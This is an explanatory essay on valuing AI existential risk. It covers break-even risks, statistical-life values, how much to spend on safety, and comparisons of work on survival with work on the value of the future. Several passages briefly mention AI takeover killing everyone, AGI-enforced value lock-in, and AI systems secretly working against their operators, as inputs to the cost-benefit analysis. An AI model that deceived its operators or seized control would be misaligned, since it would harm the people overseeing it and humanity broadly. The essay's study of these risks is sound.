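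Taking the gain from one version of the split and the loss from the other can reverse a decision. AI raises this person's life expectancy as long as the risk of death is below one in three, since a two-thirds chance of living 60 more years averages 40 years, the same as without AI. Subtracting the larger loss from the smaller gain wrongly lowers that limit to 25%, while subtracting the smaller loss from the larger gain wrongly raises it to 50%. At a risk of 30%, life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, but someone who made the first mistake would report a loss of four years (a gain of 14 less a loss of 18).

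Quality of life belongs in the value factor. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the person lives for 60 years, each half as good as an ordinary year. The expected value with AI is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 48 quality-adjusted years, so the gain falls from 14 to 8, although the risk of death is still 10%.

### How much risk a longer life could justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this split to everyone alive today. His survival factor is 1 minus the risk that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. His value factor is remaining life expectancy multiplied by a weight for quality of life, measured in quality-adjusted life years.

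He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it cured ageing, he supposes, people of every age would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now. That is about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if the risk, x, satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The break-even risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary with how long and how good life would be after a successful launch:

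| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The 97% figure is not a recommendation to launch. At that risk, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, but everyone almost certainly dies at once, and all of the gain comes from a 3% chance of living for many centuries. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, and Bostrom says other important factors would matter to an overall judgement.

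Discounting future years of life at 3% lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 44%. With a constant chance of dying each year, it reduces 40 expected years to about 18 and 1,400 to about 33. This fits Bostrom's results for a world without safety progress, where at the same rate he advises launching at once if the risk is 20% and never launching if it is 50%.

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but a person then has to survive the wait as well as the launch. Someone with 40 years of life expectancy has about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and nobody discounts the future. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of waiting would remove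 roughly two more percentage points of risk, which is no longer enough to make up for the people who would die during it.

These averages hide conflicts between people's interests. Bostrom points out that old people have less time to wait than young ones. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to everyone's life. Life expectancy would rise to 21 years (0.7 × 30) for someone with 10 years left, but fall to 56 (0.7 × 80) for someone with 60 years left.

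### The value of a statistical life

Governments often have to compare lives with money, for example when deciding whether a safer road is worth building. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists would then put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks and doesn't imply that anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

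Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of finding this rate. Researchers can ask people what they would pay, or observe, for instance, how much they spend on smoke alarms or how much extra they earn for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

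The studies often use risks of around one in 10,000, so applying the rate to AI extends it to much larger risks. A 1% risk is a hundred times as large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million, which most people could never pay.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses this rate to ask how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left and their life is worth $10 million, each remaining year is worth $250,000. Jones estimates that the average American consumes roughly $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

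In Jones's simplest model, the survival factor is e^(−δT), the chance of surviving T years of AI use with an extinction risk of δ per year. The value factor is the welfare survivors get from their higher consumption. He converts welfare into years' worth of consumption.

Suppose that each year of AI use raises consumption by 10%, and that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. For each year of life people have ahead of them, running the AI for another year then gains them 0.1 years' consumption. If the risk of death from AI is 1% a year, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 0.06, so the AI is worth running. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 0.12 and people should stop at once. The result also depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. Curvature changes how much income a year of life is worth, and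 this can move the highest total risk worth taking from about one in three to a few percent.

Longer lives can be compared with existential risk without an exchange rate because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units." A second version of his model has a single risk of extinction, δ, so the survival factor is 1 − δ. It also adds longer lives to the value factor. In one case, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29%.

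Jones also gives a stripped-down example, in which N people are born each year and live for LE years:

welfare = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

Here u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year of consumption, c. If AI doubled LE and changed nothing else, it would raise total welfare at any risk below 50%. Unlike Bostrom's calculation, these totals include people born later.

Jones acknowledges that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is 10% either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they care about something besides the years that people alive today would lose, such as the existence of future generations.

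### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but the money protects decades of life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

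The $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money would remove. In Jones's model, a typical person with income y chooses how much to spend on safety, x, so as to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

The first term, u(y − x), is the welfare from the consumption people can still afford after the spending. It isn't multiplied by the survival factor because the danger comes only at the end of a period of about ten years, and people consume until then whatever happens. The survival factor is 1 − δ(x), where δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after the spending. The value factor, V, is the welfare from the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it comes later. Jones again measures welfare in years' worth of consumption. A life worth $10 million comes to about 180 years' worth, or about 120 after he accounts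 for discounting and the ten years that have passed.

His baseline has a 1% risk, of which unlimited spending could remove half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes with one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
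|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| A life after AI is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life after AI is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also care about a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because the benefit of spending depends on their product. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best choice is to spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%. At a risk of 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey (which also covered severe disempowerment), the same equation gives optimal spending of about 40% of GDP.

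Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small or hard to reduce. He chose wide ranges for how well the spending works instead of estimating it from data, so the average depends heavily on those ranges. The evidence for spending something is better than the evidence for spending 8%. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion.

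Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised several problems with the paper in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. One is that some AI catastrophes, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of power, might not kill anyone. In the terms used here, these would lower the value factor instead of the chance of survival.

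He also notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops, whereas Jones's model assumes that safety spending changes only the risk. In the example with 60 years of life after AI, suppose a safety rule cuts the risk of death from 10% to 9% but slows medical progress, so that survivors live 59 years instead of 60. Life expectancy falls slightly, from 54 years to 53.7 (0.91 × 59). Jones's model would include the lower risk but not the slower medical progress.

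### A government's budget

Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life to measures that the US government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Their survival factor is each American's chance of not dying over the next decade in a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Their value factor is the value of a statistical life, in dollars.

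They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in the catastrophe. The measures therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation. Even at $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

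About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the measures pass the cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations are excluded. Under assumptions that the paper describes as more realistic, including a half-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The calculation is weakest on the size of the risk reduction, which they put at 0.1 percentage points because they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. On their cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans alive today, the measures break even at about one in 1,300, so there isn't much room for error. AI safety and governance make up only about $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. The calculation therefore supports the whole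 list much better than it supports any particular budget for AI safety.

Jones's baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP is more than a hundred times what these measures would cost each year. The two results are compatible because Shulman and Thornley ask whether these particular measures are worth their price, while Jones asks how much spending would be best if more money kept buying more safety.

### Deaths at AI-era prices

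People pay more for safety as they get richer. According to Lashkari, the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income. If AI doubled incomes, a value of $10 million would become roughly $14–20 million. Someone deciding whether AI is worth its risks might then value the deaths it causes at the higher figure, since the victims would otherwise have been rich. This is consistent if they also count the income gains for everyone, including those who die. Counting only the survivors' gains would subtract the victims' lost gains twice, because the higher figure already includes them.

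Suppose AI would leave a person's life expectancy at 40 years but raise their income enough to make the rest of their life worth $15 million instead of $10 million. The risk of death is again 10%. The correct gain is 0.9 × $15 million − $10 million = $3.5 million. The table compares the possible accounts with those for the person whose life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 60:

| Who gets the gain | What a death costs | In years | In millions of dollars |
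|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors | Life without AI | 18 − 4 = 14 | 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 |
| Everyone | Life with AI | 20 − 6 = 14 | 5.0 − 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Survivors | Life with AI | 18 − 6 = 12 | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0 |
| Everyone | Life without AI | 20 − 4 = 16 | 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0 |

In the third row, the missing $0.5 million is the 10% chance of losing the extra $5 million that AI would have brought. The gains already exclude it, and the higher price for deaths subtracts it again. (Both values of a life must also be in today's dollars. A rich person may offer more dollars for the same safety partly because each dollar matters less to them, so their offer can't go straight into the table.)

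The right value to put on a death also depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to develop AI at all can use the value of life with or without AI, provided that the gains are counted to match. Someone deciding whether to make AI safer should use the value of life with AI, because AI is coming either way and the people they save will live in that world. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% is therefore worth 0.01 × $15 million = $150,000 to the person in the example, not $100,000. For the person who would live another 60 years, it is worth 0.6 years. Those 60 years already include the two decades that AI adds, so adding another 0.2 years for them would be double counting.

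## Comparing work on survival with work on the value of the future

In the running example, with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, making survival certain would gain only 0.02, while making every surviving future ideal would gain 0.72. These figures are a reason to take work on F seriously, but donors can only fund small changes to S or F, and changes to one may cost far less than changes to the other.

### Two measures of scale

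Raising the chance of survival (S) by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × F, where F is the value of surviving futures. Raising F by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × S. A point of F is therefore worth S/F times as much as a point of S, or 8 times as much in the example.

A percentage point isn't the same share of both problems, however. Survival is 20 points short of certain, while F is 90 points short of ideal. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal shares of the two shortfalls. If we remove a share k of each, S rises by k(1 − S) and F by k(1 − F), so the gains are k(1 − S)F and kS(1 − F). Dividing the second gain by the first gives

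[S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F]

or 4 × 9 = 36. The k cancels out, so the ratio is 36 whether we remove 1% of each shortfall or all of it.

Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe, and it would close only 2.5 points of F's 90-point shortfall, or one thirty-sixth. In general, raising F to F/S does as much good as making survival certain, because S × (F/S) = F. If S is 99% and F is 1%, F only has to rise to about 1.01%.

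MacAskill and Trammell calculate both ratios for three pairs of values that they consider reasonable. The table adds the running example:

| S | F | Ratio for one percentage point | Gain from removing 1% of the risk | Gain from removing 1% of F's shortfall | Ratio for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
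| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

In the last row, Forethought's page lists gains of 0.0001 and 0.9801 for a 1% reduction. Both figures are a hundred times too large because they are the gains from solving each problem completely, but their ratio of 9,801 is right.

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of this range and put the scale of the problem with surviving futures at about 100 times that of survival. An S of 0.84 and an F of 0.05 give almost exactly that ratio. Averaging the ratios would mislead someone who can't decide between the rows. If the three published rows were equally likely, and value were on the same scale in all of them, the ratios would average about 3,400. But making survival certain would gain 0.059 on average, and making surviving futures ideal would gain 0.736, only about 12 times as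 much. The two results differ because nearly all the expected benefit of certain survival comes from the row where surviving futures are worth 0.5, and that row hardly affects the average ratio.

### When survival has the greater scale

Both ratios are above 1 when S is greater than F, and below 1 when S is smaller. Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 0.1 and the value of surviving futures (F) is 0.5. The ratio for equal shares is (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5), or one ninth, so work on survival has nine times the scale of work on the value of the future. Making survival certain would gain 0.45, compared with 0.05 for making surviving futures ideal.

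Some readers thought that the argument for working on F requires much more optimism about survival than it does. In the forum post announcing his essays, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill described humanity as perhaps closer to the "ceiling" on survival than on flourishing. One reader took this to mean a chance of survival above 90% and replied that nobody who had studied AI alignment closely could be so confident. Another reader pointed out that MacAskill's own example has a 20% risk of catastrophe. If F is 0.1, the problem with surviving futures has the greater scale as long as the risk is below 90%. A pessimist about AI can therefore accept the claim about scale, though the difference shrinks as the risk rises. The ratio for equal shares is 36 at a risk of 20% and 2.25 at a risk of 80%.

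### What an extra dollar does

Work on the larger problem can still be a worse use of money. In the running example, removing half of the risk of catastrophe would gain 0.01, while closing 1% of F's shortfall would gain 0.0072. If those were the most anyone could achieve for the same money, work on survival would be the better choice, even though F's shortfall has 36 times the scale.

MacAskill and Trammell use a framework that effective altruists often apply to such choices, in a version by Owen Cotton-Barratt. It splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

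good per dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per dollar)

The first factor is scale, so the relevant ratio here is the one for equal shares. The second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness, which matters because a dollar is a larger proportion of a small budget than of a big one.

They guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, after adjusting for the quality of the money and labour. Their reason is that most people badly want to stay alive. At the usual US value of a statistical life, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but clearer signs of danger could turn some of this latent demand into actual spending. Hardly anyone has a similar desire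 for distant galaxies to be put to their best use, or for a misaligned AI to create a somewhat better future after killing everyone.

Popular causes can include neglected problems. Many people work against autocracy, for instance, but very few work on preventing military coups carried out with AI.

One reader of MacAskill's post doubted that fear would produce much spending, since people spend more on their local sports teams than on research to stop ageing, which kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. MacAskill answered that dying in the next ten years is different, and that people will pay huge sums to avoid it. Another reader argued that a company that stops building dangerous AI may only leave a competitor to build it, so everyone could want safety and still not get it. If latent demand stays latent for such reasons, survival will remain more neglected than MacAskill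 and Trammell expect, and working on F will have less of an advantage.

### Whether work on F is tractable

MacAskill and Trammell think that if the case for work on F fails, it is probably because the work isn't tractable enough. They guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and call this their least certain number.

The lack of public demand for work on F makes it both neglected and harder to do. A safety advocate can tell people that they are in danger, while someone working on F may have to persuade them to care about something new. Some people will resist because it threatens their interests, for example if giving AI systems welfare rights would cost them money. Work on F is also harder for one organisation to do alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for alignment research without anyone else's agreement, but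 rules for digital minds or for space usually need national laws, and often international ones.

A participant in *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected that a country with a decisive advantage could ignore a space treaty, that later governments or companies could override it, and that the people now working on space governance may never be in a position to influence it. Moorhouse agreed that we shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold. He defended research on space mainly because most physical resources are there and AI could bring expansion within decades, and he thought some policies might work without a treaty. He didn't think space governance should become effective altruism's next big cause. His answer supports exploratory research, but it doesn't show that anyone has a way to change who gets the resources in space.

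MacAskill and Trammell argue that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. They assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. If a typical doubling solves 10%, a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost solved after one doubling, so few large and neglected problems can be that easy.

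Under the same assumption, their own guess implies that if work on survival is typical, a problem 100 times less tractable would be only 1% solved after a thousandfold increase in resources. Closing 1% of F's shortfall would still be worth 0.0072 in the running example, over a third as much as making survival certain.

MacAskill and Trammell put more weight on history. A decade ago, donors who wanted to fund work on AI takeover had almost no options besides the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical that the area was tractable. Research and new organisations changed that, and now there are dozens of places to work or donate. This is some evidence that early work can open up a field. But AI safety is a success that people remember, and a fair test would also count the fields that looked just as hard and stayed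 hard. AI safety could also draw on growing public fear of AI, which MacAskill and Trammell say most work on F lacks.

### Whether the guesses imply comparable priority

MacAskill and Trammell expect their guesses about neglectedness and tractability to roughly cancel out, and they conclude that work on F is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival. But if those two factors cancel, work on F keeps its 100-fold advantage in scale. At the ends of their ranges least favourable to F, an extra dollar spent on F does 100 × 10 ÷ 100 = 10 times as much good as one spent on survival. At the most favourable ends, it does 100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000 times as much.

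*The Case for Trying to Make Good Futures Better*, a post on the EA Forum, concludes more boldly that extra work on better futures beats reducing existential risk. That conclusion fits the numbers better than "the same ballpark" does. MacAskill says in his introduction to the essays that doubts about tractability keep him from being confident that F deserves higher priority. But at a scale of 100, work on F would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable for an extra dollar to do equal good in both areas, which is far outside the range he and Trammell give.

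The guesses do support comparable priority if the question is how to divide the whole budget. With logarithmic returns, the best division gives each problem money in proportion to its scale multiplied by its tractability. How neglected each problem is today doesn't affect this division, because neglectedness only describes present budgets. Work on F should then get between 100 ÷ 100 = 1 and 100 ÷ 10 = 10 times as much as work on survival. With the running example's ratio of 36 instead of 100, it should get 0.36 to 3.6 times as much, or about 26% to 78% of the total. If work on F now gets only a tenth to a hundredth as much as work on survival, its funding should grow a great deal, until an extra dollar does equal good in both areas.

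A participant in the discussion thread asked whether this means radically reducing spending on nuclear risk and biorisk. It could, if the total budget were fixed and funders trusted these guesses enough to act on them. Alternatively, new money could go to work on F until the budgets were in better proportion. Organisations would need time to absorb it, and MacAskill and Trammell say the field is so undeveloped that people often find it hard to contribute usefully. They recommend a mixture of both kinds of work and expect personal fit to decide most people's careers. They suggest that many people interested in F build up skills or savings until there are more opportunities.

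The comparison is also less favourable to F at the cautious end of the published table, where the scale ratio is 1.9 instead of 100. At that ratio, an extra dollar for F does between 0.19 and 19 times as much good as a dollar for survival. That row also has the highest value of F, so people who think ordinary good futures are already close to the best have much less reason to change what they fund.

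### Whether improvements wash out

Suppose a project improves society in 2040 but has no detectable effect by 2200. It has hardly changed F, because nearly all the future's value comes after that. A reader of MacAskill's announcement asked why his proposals look so different from vaccines or better treatment of chickens, which also improve the future. The reply was that it is hard to say how those gains would affect civilisation in a million years.

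Extinction appears to be an exception because it is permanent. If only effects on extinction last, F is low but people can do nothing about it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) answers that this reasoning also undermines much of the usual work on survival. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so preventing this is good for the long term only if a human civilisation would predictably be better than the AI's. That is a judgement about how good the future will be, not about whether there is one. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects should try to keep any civilisation from Earth alive, whether human or AI, and that AI alignment would then no longer be a priority.

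If humans went extinct, another species from Earth or aliens might replace us in our part of the universe. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, which is close to MacAskill's estimates, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first appears, assuming the replacements would be as good as us.

This shows that sceptics can't consistently make an exception for AI takeover, but it doesn't show that smaller improvements last. Forethought sets three conditions for that. The effect must depend on what people do, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse.

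AI could meet the second condition by removing the usual causes of change. Rulers die, their successors have different values, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A dominant government could do this by training an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then giving it control of the police and army. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that their goals hadn't changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

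The method doesn't require a world government. Two countries could permanently bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Other technologies could have similar effects. People who no longer age could stay in power indefinitely, and rulers who can design the next generation can choose what its members will want.

Dividing up space is the other main route. Attackers would have trouble aiming at targets light years away, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that whoever first settled a star system might therefore keep it indefinitely, even against a much richer enemy. Control of our own solar system's resources could decide who reaches other stars first. According to MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or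 company that seized the unclaimed resources could have a billion times more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. It could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

The post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its values wouldn't last for ever. This matters less if defence really is easier than attack in space, because a civilisation could then keep its territory after meeting the aliens. Otherwise, the aliens would also take resources from a civilisation that safety work had saved, so both kinds of work would lose value.

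MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If he is right, someone who knew the state of the world in 2100 would still face, on average, about two thirds of today's variance. The estimate is his judgement rather than the result of a model, and it concerns how much will be settled this century. That could be a great deal even if nobody working on F today can influence it.

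The third condition, predictability, is the hardest to meet. A constitution that lasts for a trillion years will preserve its drafters' mistakes as well as their good decisions. One of MacAskill's readers said that improving F is more robustly good than improving survival, since survival only helps if the future is good. A second reader replied that this doesn't hold in practice, because giving digital minds legal rights, for example, might protect them but also hand them control. MacAskill accepted that any particular project to improve F might not be robust. If a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were sure to help.

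Even so, the chance that an improvement lasts doesn't have to be high. In the running example, closing a given share of F's shortfall is worth 36 times as much as removing the same share of the risk, or 3.6 times as much if the improvement has only a 10% chance of lasting. The two are worth the same when that chance is about 2.8%.

### Whether the work would come too late

The fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop. If AGI arrives sooner than that, work on F that starts now may not be ready in time. MacAskill and Trammell think this work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away.

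If AGI arrives later, there is a case for waiting. The problem of governing distant galaxies arises at a later stage of AI development than the problem of preventing an AI takeover, and by then AI could do much of the research. Early work could turn out to be irrelevant or have unintended effects. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this often greatly reduces the value of early work, but they think its expected value can still be very high after a 90% reduction.

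A participant in the thread wanted to pause AI development as soon as possible, partly to spend the time on problems such as making AI better at philosophy. Moorhouse tentatively thought that a pause might be ten times more useful for those problems if it came once AI could help solve them. But the participant had also argued that some opportunities exist only early in the transition to advanced AI, and that nobody can recover them later.

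Forethought considers the argument for putting the work off "generally overstated". Future AI labour will help only if someone directs it at these problems, and people who don't care about F today may not direct it there. Some decisions also can't wait. Governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, which could set a precedent for larger claims in space, and companies are already choosing the values they train into AI. MacAskill and Trammell compare such decisions to the small versions of alignment that researchers study in today's models. The comparison fits AI values better than space, because later AI systems may be developed from today's, while a rule about asteroids could easily have no effect on who owns a galaxy.

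Timing also affects whether improvements last. A reform has to survive until AI or the division of outer space can make it permanent, which is easier if AGI arrives in five years than in fifty, though early AGI also leaves less time to achieve the reform.

### Projects that change both factors

Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in Tremlett's discussion thread on existential choices that "a lot of work people do has impacts on both things." For such projects, the choice between S and F matters less than the sum of the existential and trajectory impacts. A side effect on F can easily outweigh the intended effect on S. In the running example, a safety project that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 basis points gains 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If it also lowers F by more than about 1.25 basis points, it does more harm than good. That could happen if the project made AI easy to control but mostly helped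 a small group take power.

A reader commenting on MacAskill's announcement argued that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also been one of the main sources of human progress. A single world power might make survival more likely but surviving futures worse. MacAskill accepted the historical claim with some caveats but doubted that it would hold in a world with AGI. He could also see a case for a single decision-maker. If the value of the future is the product of many factors, it helps if they all succeed or fail together, which is more likely if one person or group controls them all. He said he felt torn, though he shared the reader's preference for spreading power. A project that slows competition could therefore raise S, but we don't know whether it would raise or lower F.

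Other projects might help both factors. Another reader works on ways to feed people and restore electricity after a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic, and has thought since about 2018 that the main long-term benefit of this work isn't preventing extinction. Countries that knew they could feed everyone might keep trading with each other instead of fighting over food, and people who had cooperated through a disaster might pass better values on to later AI. MacAskill agreed that preventing a nuclear war could improve the values of the future, since the war would destroy many of the leading democracies, but he wanted a fuller argument for resilience. That argument depends on several effects that nobody has measured. But because a point of F is worth eight points of S in the running example, even a small effect on values could account for most of such a project's benefit.

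### Two projects compared

Suppose a donor is choosing between two AI projects. A safety project costs $100 million and develops better ways to detect AI systems that secretly work against their operators. It would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 basis points and leave F unchanged. A charter project costs $20 million and drafts rules for AI-enforced institutions, such as a requirement to share power and allow later revisions. The rules have a 5% chance of being adopted and, if adopted, a 10% chance of lasting. If they last, F rises by 0.02. These numbers are invented, and a catastrophe is assumed to leave nothing of value.

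The safety project adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 basis point, of the value of the best feasible future, which is 0.01 basis points per million dollars. The charter project raises F by 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001 in expectation. Multiplying by the 80% chance of survival gives 0.00008, or 0.8 basis points, which is 0.04 basis points per million dollars. The safety project does slightly more good in total, but the charter project does four times as much per dollar.

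The ranking depends on several of the invented numbers. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row that changes both S and F:

| Assumption | Safety project, basis points per $1 million | Charter project, basis points per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Adopted rules have a 2.5% chance of lasting | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Adopted rules have a 1% chance of lasting | 0.010 | 0.004 |
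| Rules that last have a 60% chance of raising F by 0.02 and a 40% chance of lowering it by 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| F is 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| S is 0.1 and F is 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| The safety project also raises F by 1 basis point | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| The safety project also lowers F by 2 basis points | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The ranking flips if adopted rules have less than a 2.5% chance of lasting, or if F is above 0.4, which is within the range MacAskill considers reasonable. The safety project would do worse than the table shows if the worlds it rescued were worse than average.

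The chance of adoption and the chance of lasting affect the comparison only through their product. In the original example, the charter project has a one in 200 chance of permanently changing the future, and it stays ahead of the safety project as long as that chance is above one in 800. A donor can't use past cases to judge whether it is, because nobody has yet built an institution that AI enforces. The safety project's 10 basis points are also a guess, but its developers can at least test whether their methods detect deception in current AI systems.
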